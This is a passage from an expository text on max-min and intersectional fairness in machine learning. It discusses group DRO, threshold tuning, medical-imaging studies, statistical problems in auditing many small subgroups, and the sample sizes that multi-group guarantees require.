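Cutting every subgroup to the size of the smallest leaves few people when there are many subgroups. Suppose 10,000 people fall into 32 subgroups and the smallest has ten members. Discarding leaves 320 people, or nobody if the smallest subgroup is empty. Sampling each subgroup equally often keeps everyone, but the network is trained on each of those ten people about 31 times in every 10,000 draws, which makes them easier to memorise.

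### Choosing models and thresholds on validation data

Developers usually train many versions of a model and choose between them using validation data, which is held out from training and separate from the final test set. Idrissi and colleagues chose every model in their table by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the test sets fell by an average of 14.9 points for group DRO and 15.6 points for average-loss training. Group labels mattered less for training than for choosing a model. The best method that trained without them was only 4.3 points behind group DRO.

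*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that relies on validation data more directly. It leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group, choosing the thresholds that best meet the user's objective on that data.

They first show why training data are unsuitable for enforcing parity. A decision tree fitted the Adult income data perfectly, so its error rate was zero in every group and Fairlearn, which enforces parity on training data, had nothing to correct. On new data, the groups' true positive rates differed by 8.8 points, compared with 1.1 points under OxonFair. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that parity similarly failed to carry over on COMPAS, especially with few training examples. In some cases, methods meant to improve fairness doubled the difference between training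 and test results.

Delaney and colleagues also tested the max-min objective on the income data, with groups that combine sex and income. On new data, worst-group accuracy was 59.6% for average-loss training, 77.9% for an existing max-min method and 80.5% for OxonFair. Overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.6% with OxonFair. The existing max-min method's worst-group accuracy fell 7.3 points from its training level of 85.2%. Average-loss training had a larger drop of 10.7 points, so the advantage of max-min training persisted on new data.

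All of this depends on having enough examples from each group in the validation data. Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because otherwise there would have been too few pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy reliably. A random validation set of the same size would have contained about 14 water birds on land, and an accuracy of 85% measured on 14 birds has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. They could fix this because they were making the pictures themselves, but a hospital or a court has to work with the people in its records.

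Trying more models increases the risk of choosing one that did well by chance. Suppose 50 models are each right 80% of the time for a subgroup with ten people in the validation data. If their errors are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one model gets all ten right. That model would look perfect for the subgroup but be no better than the rest. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance is lower in practice, but the bias remains.

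Even a group with hundreds of people may be too small. Delaney and colleagues divided COMPAS into three racial groups, the smallest of which had 350 people in the test set, and they report that this made most fairness measures unstable and hard to enforce. OxonFair's search also slows as the number of groups grows, because it tries combinations of thresholds: going from four groups to five raised the search time from 0.8 to 43 seconds.

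### Patient records

In the photographs, a shortcut worked for most examples and failed for a small group. Studies of medical models test max-min training on ordinary demographic groups, without adding a shortcut. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used records of 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals and of 21,139 and 30,680 patients from two intensive care databases. The models predicted death in hospital in all three databases. For Stanford patients, they also predicted long stays and readmission within 30 days.

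The researchers grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex and by age, one attribute at a time. Their baseline was training one model to minimize average loss over all patients. They compared this with training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, selecting models by the worst group's validation results, and using five versions of group DRO. They measured AUC, average loss and calibration error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual risk.

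Other methods rarely improved on average-loss training. In predicting deaths at Stanford, group DRO's only improvement was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90. Some versions also improved overall calibration for long stays. No method improved the readmission model, and average-loss training did best for every group in the intensive care data. Equal sampling made one notable improvement, cutting the calibration error for Black patients at Stanford from 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points.

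Part of the problem is deciding which group is worst off. The death rate was 4.1% for the oldest patients and 0.6% for those aged 30 to 45. A model that assigned every patient the death rate of their age group would have a cross-entropy loss of about 0.17 for the oldest group and 0.04 for the younger one. Max-min training on raw loss would therefore give the most weight to the oldest patients, even if it could do little to improve their predictions. The model ranked risk equally poorly among the oldest patients and those aged 18 to 30, with an AUC of 0.73 for both, but deaths were so rare among patients aged 18 to 30 that their loss would be low.

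Pfohl and colleagues anticipated this and included a version of group DRO that subtracts the loss due to each group's death rate. When patients were grouped by age, DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. The adjusted version worsened them the least, but it still didn't beat average-loss training.

Rare outcomes make these large data sets much smaller in effect. Stanford had 24,638 patients aged 18 to 30, but only about 170 of them died, including about 43 in the quarter of the data kept for testing. The 95% interval for the AUC for this age group runs from 0.64 to 0.80, so the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this lack of statistical power and note that max-min methods might help more with smaller data sets or more extreme imbalance. To improve predictions for a group, they recommend collecting more data on it or recording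 features that make its outcomes easier to predict.

### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, used two large public collections of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained networks to detect fractures, collapsed lungs or the absence of any disease. They again grouped patients separately by race and ethnicity, by sex, and by four age bands. They tested group DRO, adversarially reweighted learning and a method that trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. They also tested four parity methods and separate models for each group.

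For the worst group, none of these methods beat average-loss training with equal sampling on any measure. Group DRO made no significant difference, and the two methods that work without group labels tended to make the models worse. Equal sampling sometimes improved on ordinary average-loss training. The parity methods equalised error rates only when developers gave parity a large weight. This made the models worse for every group, which is another case of levelling down.

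A radiologist on the team then checked 1,200 reports that an automatic program had labelled as showing no disease. Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. They were least accurate for patients over 80, the group for which the models also performed worst, and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. This is a real case of labelling errors concentrated in the group that max-min training is meant to help.

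The check included intersections of sex and ethnicity, with roughly 200 reports each, and found no significant differences in label accuracy. With samples of that size, a difference between two subgroups would have to be about nine percentage points to reach significance, so smaller differences could exist.

The worst-served age group can change with the task and the measure. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that patients under 40 had the lowest F1-scores in three collections. They made up 6.3% of one collection but 31.8% of another, so small numbers alone do not explain the result. The F1-score also tends to be lower when a disease is rare, which may lower younger patients' scores.

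*MEDFAIR*, a broader comparison of 11 methods on 10 medical image datasets, found no significant improvement in fairness over average-loss training. The rule for choosing between trained models mattered more than the training method, as in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments.

### Why average-loss training is hard to beat

*When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) helps explain these findings. It proves that average-loss and max-min training perform equally well for the worst-off group if the available models are flexible enough and a person's group can be worked out from the features.

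If a network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray and apply different rules to men and women, it can use the best rule for each. Improving predictions for either sex lowers the average loss, so training on average loss pushes the network toward both rules. Max-min training can't improve on the best rule for the worst-off group. The linear models in the bicycle and crime examples were less flexible, so improving predictions for one group could worsen them for another.

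Delaney and colleagues point out that the result does not cover groups defined partly by the correct answer, as in the bird and celebrity photographs. A network can't determine for certain whether a person belongs to the group "blond men", because hair color is the label it predicts. For borderline photographs of men, predicting blond hair helps blond men as a group and hurts men with other hair colors. Max-min training and moving the decision threshold both change how the network classifies these photographs.

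The two methods can perform equally well on a subgroup and both still perform poorly. If the subgroup has ten members in the training data, both methods may have too few examples to find the best rule for it.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked whether the choice of groups explains why these methods so often fail. They started from a real X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex had not closed the gap. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as clues to disease, and that these were more common in one sex. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for men and women.

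Alloula and colleagues recreated this problem in four data sets and trained 306 models with group DRO, resampling and two other methods. In their X-ray data, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading clue was a pacemaker. The clue predicted the diagnosis correctly for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in the training data, but only half the time in the test data.

The table gives accuracy for the worse-served of the two groups that showed the gap. In the X-ray data, those groups were the two sexes. The figures are averages for group DRO and resampling.

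| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 70.5% |
| The two groups that showed the gap | 69.4% |
| Four random groups | 69.3% |
| Label and misleading clue | 77.9% |
| Label, misleading clue and the groups that showed the gap | 79.2% |

Training on groups defined by sex was no more useful than training on random groups, even though an audit by sex would have identified the right patients to worry about. Reweighting men and women cannot stop the program from relying on the clue, because the clue is right at least 80% of the time for both. Grouping patients by both the label and the clue lets the program give more weight to those for whom the clue is wrong.

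Alloula and colleagues also split groups at random into smaller ones and found no significant change, which suggests that adding subgroups isn't necessarily harmful. But their finest divisions had only eight groups, and even the rarest combination of label, clue and sex made up 1.25% of the training data. They also measured accuracy for one attribute at a time, so their results don't show what happened at intersections.

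Group DRO can still help when the groups match a known shortcut and the training set is small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested it with training sets of about 800 images, and it raised average accuracy across the groups on most data sets. In one test, the model misclassified nearly all images from the minority groups before the correction and classified about half of them correctly afterwards. Two newer methods usually improved accuracy more.

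*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that the gain holds for intersecting attributes. Its method combines several specialised models and adds a worst-group term to the average loss. Increasing the weight on that term generally improved results for the worst-off group, and a small weight gave most of the gain. Worst-group results generally stayed strong across subgroups formed from different combinations of sensitive attributes. However, the study split continuous attributes such as age at the median or into quarters, which tends to keep subgroups large.

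Another way to avoid small subgroups is to simulate the subjects. *FAST-CAD* (2025) applies group DRO to stroke diagnosis with 12 subgroups, formed from three age bands, two sexes and two postures. Its 2,430 subjects are computer simulations, about 200 per subgroup on average. Designers can simulate enough people to fill any subgroup, but how useful the simulations are for a rare group depends on how much the designers already know about how strokes look in that group.

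## Census data and audits: measuring the worst-off subgroup as attributes are added

Someone has to measure how well a model serves each subgroup, regardless of how it was trained. When there are many small subgroups, the lowest measured score tends to be lower than the true minimum, and it often belongs to a subgroup that isn't the worst-off.

### A fair model that looks unfair

Suppose a model is right for 80% of the people in every subgroup, and an auditor has 10,000 test cases split evenly among the subgroups. The true minimum is 80%, but the measured scores vary by chance, and the auditor reports the lowest one.

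With 64 subgroups, each has about 156 people, and its measured score has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If the measured scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the 64 will on average be 2.34 standard errors below the mean, or 72.5%. The last column of the table instead assumes that one subgroup has a true score of 70% and the rest remain at 80%. It shows how often that subgroup would have the lowest measured score, with ties broken at random.

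| Subgroups | People in each | Expected lowest score if all are truly at 80% | Chance of finding the one subgroup truly at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 79.2% | almost 100% |
| 64 | about 156 | 72.5% | about 70% |
| 256 | about 39 | 61.9% | about 12% |
| 1,024 | about 10 | about 33% | about 1% |

The first three expected scores use the normal approximation. The last row uses exact binomial probabilities because the approximation fails for subgroups of ten, whose scores can only be multiples of 10%. Of the 1,024 subgroups, about 34 would score 50% or lower and about 110 would have perfect scores, although the model works equally well for all of them. With 256 subgroups, an auditor who tried to help the subgroup with the lowest score would usually pick the wrong one.

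On average, the lowest measured score is lower than the true score of the worst-off subgroup. This is because it can't be higher than that subgroup's own measured score, which is right on average. The error is largest when many subgroups have similar true scores, since any of them can come last by chance. It almost disappears when one subgroup is far below the others and has enough people, as with darker-skinned women in the face analysis audit.

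Comparing the lowest score with the highest is even more misleading. With 256 subgroups, the expected highest score is about 98%, so the min-max ratio would be about 0.63. The model would fail the 0.8 rule of thumb even though it performs equally well on every subgroup.

Empty subgroups cause the opposite error, because a subgroup without a score can't be the lowest. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) divided the COMPAS reoffending records by race, age and sex and found no Asian or Native American women under 25. They left these subgroups out of their charts. A model could be wrong about every such woman without changing the measured minimum.

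### Correcting measures of difference

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the gap and the ratio between the best and worst scores. In simulations, they divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups. All six measures overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem more unequal by language than by age just because the data contain more languages than age bands.

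The variance between groups is the easiest measure to correct, because its error has a simple formula. If σ_k is the standard error of group k's score, then

expected measured variance = true variance + average of σ_k²

If 100 groups of 50 people each all have a true score of 80%, the true variance between groups is zero, but the expected measured variance is 0.16/50, or 0.0032. An auditor would expect the same variance from scores measured without error that had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The correction estimates each σ_k² from the data and subtracts their average from the measured variance. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

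They also found a problem with the bootstrap, a common way to get an uncertainty interval. It repeatedly redraws people at random from each group and recalculates the variance each time. Every redraw adds sampling noise to scores that are already noisy, so a double correction is needed to remove noise from both sources. In a simulation with 100 truly equal groups, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance with no correction or a single correction, while 99.7% did with the double correction. When the groups' true scores ranged from 10% to 90%, coverage was 15.4% with no correction, 67.6% with the single correction and 94.9% with the double correction.

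Lum and colleagues then trained a model on the Adult income data from the 1994 US census. They compared five racial groups, eight age bands and the 40 combinations of the two, many of which contained only one person. Judging by the uncorrected intervals, the true positive rate (the share of high earners whom the model identified) differed by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the differences could have been due to chance.

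This correction helps determine whether there is any inequality to explain, but it doesn't correct the minimum or identify the worst-off subgroup. It can also miss the kind of harm that matters most under max-min fairness. Suppose there are 100 groups of 50 people, and the true score is 50% for one group and 80% for the others. The variance of the true scores is only 0.0009, which is hard to distinguish from zero when noise adds about 0.0032. But the worst-off group's measured score would typically be about five standard errors below 80%, much lower than the lowest of 100 equal groups would be likely to fall by chance.

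### Choosing groups in Census data

The auditor also has to decide which subgroups to measure. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, studied this with five data sets drawn from 2018 US Census Bureau records for California, using tasks such as predicting income, employment and travel time to work. They compared an ordinary neural network with five algorithms designed to make predictions fairer. Depending on the experiment, they combined race with sex, race with disability, or marital status with sex and sometimes disability. Their main measure was the largest gap in true positive rate between any two subgroups.

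In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained algorithms with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders under one combined label, two labels, or more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. They always measured the gap between the finest groups. Training with the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gap. On travel time, an algorithm trained with two labels had the smallest gap overall, 3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one.

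Wang and colleagues also tried three ways of handling people whose recorded race was "Other": keeping them as a separate group, assigning each person to the race of the most similar person in the data, and leaving them out of training. Keeping them separate often worked best for predicting employment, but reassigning them worked better for predicting income with two of the algorithms. They conclude that developers need both knowledge of the groups and experiments to choose training labels, and they warn against reassigning people's identities without human oversight.

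They recommend evaluating on the finest groups available, with error bars for the small ones. Finer groups make it harder to overlook a badly served subgroup, but also lower the expected minimum by chance. They give few subgroup sizes. In the Asian American and Pacific Islander experiment, each group had at least 300 people and at least 30 with a positive label. A group with only 30 positive cases would have about nine in the 30% of the data they kept for testing, which is very few for comparing true positive rates.

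Wang and colleagues base their warning about rebalancing small groups on moral concerns, not an experiment. Reweighting methods that learn their own weights leave the model to determine whose data count for more. Creating artificial faces for an under-represented group can produce images that recall blackface, even if they improve the model. Wang and colleagues leave open whether such images would be acceptable if no person ever saw them.

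They also found that narrowing the gap between groups can leave their order unchanged. Among Black and white men and women, one reweighting algorithm reduced the largest gap in true positive rate from 13.9 to 2.8 points. Yet on average, every algorithm still ranked the subgroup with the lowest share of high earners below the subgroup with the highest. If many employers used models with the same ordering, small disadvantages could add up for the same people. A single minimum describes only one model, so it can't measure this cumulative effect.

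### Adding imaginary people

The simplest way to steady a small subgroup's score is to combine it with a prior, a starting assumption about what the score is likely to be. Foulds and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds imaginary people to each subgroup before calculating its rates. If a of the imaginary people are right predictions and b are wrong ones, a subgroup with c right predictions among n people gets a score of

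(c + a)/(n + a + b)

The result depends heavily on how many imaginary people there are and how well the model serves them.

| Prior | Subgroup with 3 of 10 right | Subgroup with 10 of 10 right | Empty subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | no score |
| One right, one wrong | 33% | 92% | 50% |
| 10 people, 80% right | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| 100 people, 80% right | 75% | 82% | 80% |

In the example with 1,024 subgroups, a strong prior centered on 80% would remove most of the false alarm, because the model's true accuracy is 80% for every subgroup. But the same prior would also raise the score of a subgroup whose true accuracy is only 30%. A flat prior, which adds one right and one wrong prediction to each subgroup, assumes much less but barely changes the lowest scores. An empty subgroup's score comes entirely from the prior, so it doesn't measure how the model treats that subgroup.

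Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models like this may measure fairness more accurately than raw rates. The clearest measured benefit is an interval that better reflects uncertainty. In the income data, Ferrara and colleagues examined a subgroup of two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other", comparing its rate of favorable predictions with everyone else's. The standard formula put the gap between −20.4 and −19.2 points, which looks like a precise finding of disadvantage. With a flat prior, the interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points. The standard interval was so narrow because the formula treats a measured rate of 0% or 100% as certain. The bootstrap gave the same narrow interval, since redrawing the same two people can't produce a different rate. For the 1,522 Black people in the data, all the methods gave nearly the same answer.

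### Tests that depend on subgroup size

Ferrara and colleagues build their test on this comparison. They count the favorable and unfavorable predictions inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the standard formula for the gap. Otherwise, they use the flat prior and simulate many possible values of the gap. They report a violation if the resulting 95% interval excludes zero.

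The test also shows how many people an auditor needs. If 30% of the population receives an unfavorable prediction, at least six members of a subgroup of ten must receive one before the test detects a disadvantage. If 50% do, nine of the ten must. If 90% do, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, all with unfavorable predictions. Ferrara (2026) uses the term "no-power zone" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* for subgroup sizes too small for any result to count as evidence of unfairness.

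Over 20 random splits of the income data, requiring every count to be at least 30, rather than 1, before using the standard formula reduced the number of violations modestly, from 1,159 to 1,097. The larger benefit was consistency. For one small COMPAS subgroup, a fixed ten-point threshold would have reported a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the adaptive test gave the same answer in all of them. That answer could still be wrong, because a test that can't detect a disadvantage will also consistently report no violation.

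The test checks for any difference between a subgroup and everyone else, so it detects violations of parity but doesn't identify the lowest score, which max-min fairness aims to raise. It also applies the 5% significance level to each subgroup separately, which could produce around 50 false alarms among 1,024 subgroups.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose a test closer to the max-min objective. It checks whether every subgroup reaches a minimum score c. Their "optimist" assumes the model is fair unless the data show that some subgroup falls below c, while their "pessimist" assumes it is unfair unless the data show that every subgroup is above c. For each subgroup, the test uses a range of 1.64 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy.

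The optimist uses the top of each subgroup's range, and the pessimist uses the bottom. Each then takes the lowest subgroup value as the result for the whole model. Himmelreich and colleagues liken the pessimist's approach to the maximin rule because it gives priority to the worst case the evidence allows.

With 1,024 subgroups of ten people each, the lowest score is often three right out of ten, which gives a range of 6% to 54% for that subgroup's accuracy. The optimist would wrongly conclude that some subgroup is below 70%, and the pessimist could certify an accuracy of only 6%. Himmelreich and colleagues note that this calculation ignores the number of subgroups tested. A standard correction for 1,024 tests would raise the top of the range to about 87%, which removes the optimist's false alarm, but it would also lower the bottom to zero, so the pessimist could certify nothing. Statistical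 methods can't determine which error is worse. A bank that has to prove its model is fair has a reason to collect more data, while a bank whose model is presumed fair may prefer not to collect it.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested this last concern on 18 benchmark data sets by training models on growing samples of the subgroup that set the limit. Both the optimist's and the pessimist's limits tended to rise as the samples grew. At least in these tests, the extra data improved the model enough that the optimist's approach did not penalise collecting them.

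### Minimum sizes

Audit tools often ignore subgroups below a certain size. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for medical imaging, lets the user set a minimum subgroup size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. Sutariya and Petersen call this pragmatic and report no measurements of how much it improves an audit. Excluding small subgroups makes the lowest subgroup score steadier, but that score is then the lowest only among the subgroups that remain. In the example above, a cut-off of 30 people would remove all 1,024 subgroups.

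The toolbox also uses intervals that suit small samples and corrects for the number of tests. It limits that number by comparing each subgroup only with people who differ from it on every attribute. For instance, it would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, and leave out younger men and older women. This is a serious weakness because the tests can miss inequality between subgroups that differ on only some attributes. In the fairness gerrymandering example, the toolbox would compare Black women only with white men (nobody in either group passes) and Black men only with white women (everybody in both groups passes). Its significance tests would therefore find no difference, though its charts would still show the four pass rates.

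Sampling each group separately may be a better response when the data allow it. In one of their case studies, a test of chest X-ray diagnosis, Sutariya and Petersen sampled up to 35 positive cases of each label from each of five racial groups instead of taking patients at random. This gives rare combinations of label and group a larger share of the test cases, although some combinations had fewer than 35 cases to sample.

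### Borrowing strength from related subgroups

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the small subgroups and estimates their scores using data from related ones. The main example is a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers treated the rates in 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew audit samples of 5,000. Combining four racial groups, four age bands and two sexes gave 32 subgroups. In a sample of 5,000, nearly half of these had fewer than 25 people, and only six people were Hispanic women over 80.

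The method has three steps:

1. Calculate each subgroup's raw score.
2. Fit a regression that predicts these scores from each race, age band and sex, from averages such as the number of previous hospital visits, and from a separate adjustment for each of the 32 subgroups. Subgroups with more people count for more.
3. Penalise large coefficients, so that the regression uses an adjustment only when it improves the fit enough to justify the penalty.

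The separate adjustments reproduce the raw scores when there is no penalty, while a very large penalty gives every subgroup the same score, a weighted average of the raw scores. Herlihy and colleagues choose a penalty in between by testing which one gives the best predictions on data left out of the regression. The method assumes that most subgroups resemble others of the same race, age or sex, or at least the overall average.

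Its estimates were much closer to the true rates than the raw scores were, especially for subgroups of 25 people or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rates about as often as they should. An earlier Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true rates too often.

Much of the gain seems to come from pulling extreme scores toward the average. Two older methods, the James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes, do only that, without using information about which subgroups are related. They were about as accurate as the regression, which did slightly better on small subgroups. None of these methods can add information that the sample lacks, and for false negatives the regression's intervals were still so wide that Herlihy and colleagues could not tell whether the rates differed between subgroups.

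van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, borrow strength by creating artificial test cases. They train a generator on the real test data, ask it for more people from a small subgroup, and measure the model's performance on the results. The generator can learn from the whole data set how features and outcomes go together, then fill in cases that the subgroup lacks. They report that this measures performance on minority subgroups more accurately than real test data alone.

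The method assumes that relationships learned from everyone also hold within the subgroup. An auditor can't treat 10,000 artificial people as 10,000 observations, because they all derive from the same few real people. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore train several generators and estimate uncertainty from how much their results differ. This reveals errors that vary between generators, but they could all make the same error about a subgroup that differs from the rest.

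### How pooling can hide intersectional harm

Intersectional audits look for subgroups that don't follow the pattern of their separate attributes, but borrowing strength assumes that subgroups mostly follow it. In a hypothetical audit that illustrates this conflict, three subgroups have 1,000 people each, but there are only ten Black women, for whom the model's true accuracy is 60%.

| Measured accuracy | Men | Women |
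|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 80% |
| Black | 94% | 60% (6 of 10) |

Among white people, accuracy is ten points lower for women than for men. Among men, it is four points higher for Black people than for white people. If these differences simply add up, accuracy for Black women should be 90 − 10 + 4, or 84%. A pooled estimate is a compromise between this prediction and the measured 60%. Empirical Bayes gives the measured score a weight of

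τ²/(τ² + s²)

where s is its standard error and τ is how far subgroups typically depart from the prediction. For ten people, s is about 12.6 points. If τ is 4.2 points, the weight is 10%, and the pooled estimate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 84%, or 81.6%. White women, at 80%, now appear to be the worst-off subgroup, and a max-min program using these estimates would give them priority over Black women.

More data would correct the mistake, but pooling is most attractive when an auditor has data on only ten Black women. With 100, the weight on their own score rises to 53% and the estimate drops to about 71%. With 1,000, the estimate drops to 62%.

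The auditor's choice would still be reasonable. If the true accuracy were 84%, a sample of ten would contain six or fewer right predictions about 6% of the time, so in an audit with many small subgroups some would look this bad by chance. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average across subgroups but less accurate for the few that are truly exceptional, which are the ones that matter for max-min fairness. Herlihy and colleagues likewise choose the penalty in their regression for accuracy across all subgroups, so one unusual subgroup has little influence on it.

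Real harms can differ greatly from the additive pattern. In the face analysis audit, Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, instead of the roughly 6% predicted. If an auditor had measured that 34.5% rate on the 22 darker-skinned women in the older benchmark and pooled it in the same way, again with τ at 4.2 points, the estimate would have been about 10%. That would still have been the highest error rate of any subgroup, but the problem would have looked minor.

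Herlihy and colleagues propose testing for such departures by fitting one regression with race and gender separately and another that also includes their combination, then checking whether the second fits significantly better. They applied this test to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 people. Including the combination significantly improved the fit when they treated every recording as independent, but not when they first averaged each speaker's recordings, which better reflects how many people the data contain. They conclude only that the data did not show an intersectional effect, and do not rule one out. In the same analysis, the regression pulled the estimated error rate for Black men, the worst-served subgroup, down toward the average, more strongly with 105 speakers than with 4,282 recordings.

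The test can also give false positives. Herlihy and colleagues tried it on four artificial versions of the diabetes data. It detected a combined effect of age and race in the version that contained one, but also reported one in a version where scores depended only on patients' number of diagnoses.

Wang and colleagues found with the Census data that related subgroups are a good guide for some tasks but not others. They trained each model on one subgroup, using the same number of people each time, and tested it on Black women. The table gives the AUC.

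| Training subgroup | Income | Public health insurance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| White women | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Black men | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| White men | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

For income, training on data from any subgroup worked about equally well. For public health insurance, the best mixture of Black men and white women was nearly as good as data that included Black women. For travel time, the mixture seemed to fall short, although the results were noisy. An audit that pools scores, rather than training data, relies on a similar resemblance between subgroups. Wang and colleagues could check the resemblance only because their data included enough Black women that they didn't need to pool.

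## Guarantees for every subgroup: how much data they need and whom they leave out

A guarantee goes further than an audit because it is a proof that, given a large enough sample, a model will serve new members of every protected group nearly as well as possible. How large the sample must be depends mostly on the smallest subgroup.

### Why the smallest group sets the limit

Diana and colleagues prove a limit on how far a group's error in the training data can be from its true error, meaning its expected error for new people. If the data contain n_i members of group i, then with probability at least 1 − δ the difference is at most a constant times

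√((ln(1/δ) + d × ln n_i)/n_i)

Here d is the VC dimension of the available models, a standard measure of their flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the models can, between them, label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 19 features, d is 20.

The limit has to hold for all the available models at once, because training picks a model partly for its low error on these particular people. Since the limit covers every model, the weights that max-min training puts on groups do not appear in the formula. They change which model training picks, but they can't tighten the limit for a group of ten.

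A limit that holds for all K groups at once uses ln(K/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), and it is widest for the smallest group. Suppose 10,000 people are split evenly, d is 20, δ is 5% and the unknown constant is 1. The limit is about 25 percentage points for 4 subgroups and 62 points for 32. For 1,024 subgroups of about ten people each, it exceeds 100 points and is therefore uninformative. Actual differences are often much smaller than these worst-case figures, as they were in the bicycle data.

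The trained model's true worst-group error can exceed the lowest achievable worst-group error by up to twice this limit, plus a small amount due to imperfect optimisation. More training rounds reduce only that small amount.

### Nearly the best model for every group

Multi-group learning, which Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona introduced in 2021, sets a more demanding target. Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, define it by comparison with a set H of benchmark models, such as all linear classifiers. A single predictor f must satisfy, for every group g,

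L_g(f) ≤ min_h L_g(h) + ε

where h ranges over H and ε is a small tolerance. Each group may have a different best model, and f has to be nearly as good as each of them on that model's own group.

This implies a nearly optimal max-min loss. For any group g and any benchmark model h,

L_g(f) ≤ L_g(h) + ε ≤ max_g′ L_g′(h) + ε

Because this holds for every g and h, the largest group loss of f is at most the minimax loss plus the tolerance, min_h max_g L_g(h) + ε.

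Max-min training does not necessarily achieve the multi-group guarantee, because it may raise one group's error to lower the error of another group that is harder to predict. Multi-group learning would bring each group's error close to the lowest achievable for that group.

It can do this because f doesn't have to belong to H and can combine several models, using a person's groups to choose between them. The best models for women and for Black people may disagree about a Black woman, but the target is still attainable in principle, since the best possible prediction from a person's features does at least as well on every group as any benchmark model. However, Deng and Hsu's definition, like the use of separate models, assumes the system has everyone's group memberships when it makes predictions, which is not always legal.

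### What each added attribute costs

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) works out how much data this takes when each person belongs to at most k groups. With p attributes, k is 2^p, because a group's definition can include or omit each attribute. A Black woman over 60, for example, belongs to eight groups: everyone, Black people, women, people over 60, the three pairs of these traits, and Black women over 60.

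The algorithm has four steps:

1. List the groups of each person in a sample, and keep the groups that appear often enough.
2. Train one model on the members of each remaining group.
3. Go through new examples one at a time, using only the models for the groups that each person belongs to. Raise a model's weight if it does better than the weighted average of these models, and lower it if it does worse.
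4. For a new person, choose at random among the models for that person's groups, in proportion to their weights averaged over the rounds of step 3.

Leaving out constants and some slowly growing factors, the number of people needed to protect every group with a share of at least α is

(d + ln k)/(α × ε²)

The table uses d = 20 and ε = 0.05, so each group's error may be up to five percentage points above that of its best model. The last two columns use the same even splits and independent 10% minorities as the earlier example with 10,000 people.

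| Attributes (p) | Groups per person (k) | People needed from the smallest subgroup | Total, even splits | Total, 10% minorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8,800 | 71,000 | 8.8 million |
| 5 | 32 | 9,400 | 300,000 | 940 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,800 | 11 million | 110 trillion |

Going from three attributes to ten multiplies the number of subgroups by 128. This raises the number of people needed from the smallest subgroup by only 22%, because the number of subgroups appears inside a logarithm. If each attribute splits the population evenly, the total number of people sampled must grow 156-fold, almost entirely because a randomly chosen person is 128 times less likely to belong to the smallest subgroup. Each evenly split attribute roughly doubles the total, and each attribute with a 10% minority multiplies it by about ten.

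Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single total. The totals are not recommended sample sizes, because they leave out constants and the formula has to cover the least favorable population. If subgroups resemble one another, a model trained on everyone may serve a tiny subgroup well, but nobody can guarantee this without data from that subgroup or an assumption about it.

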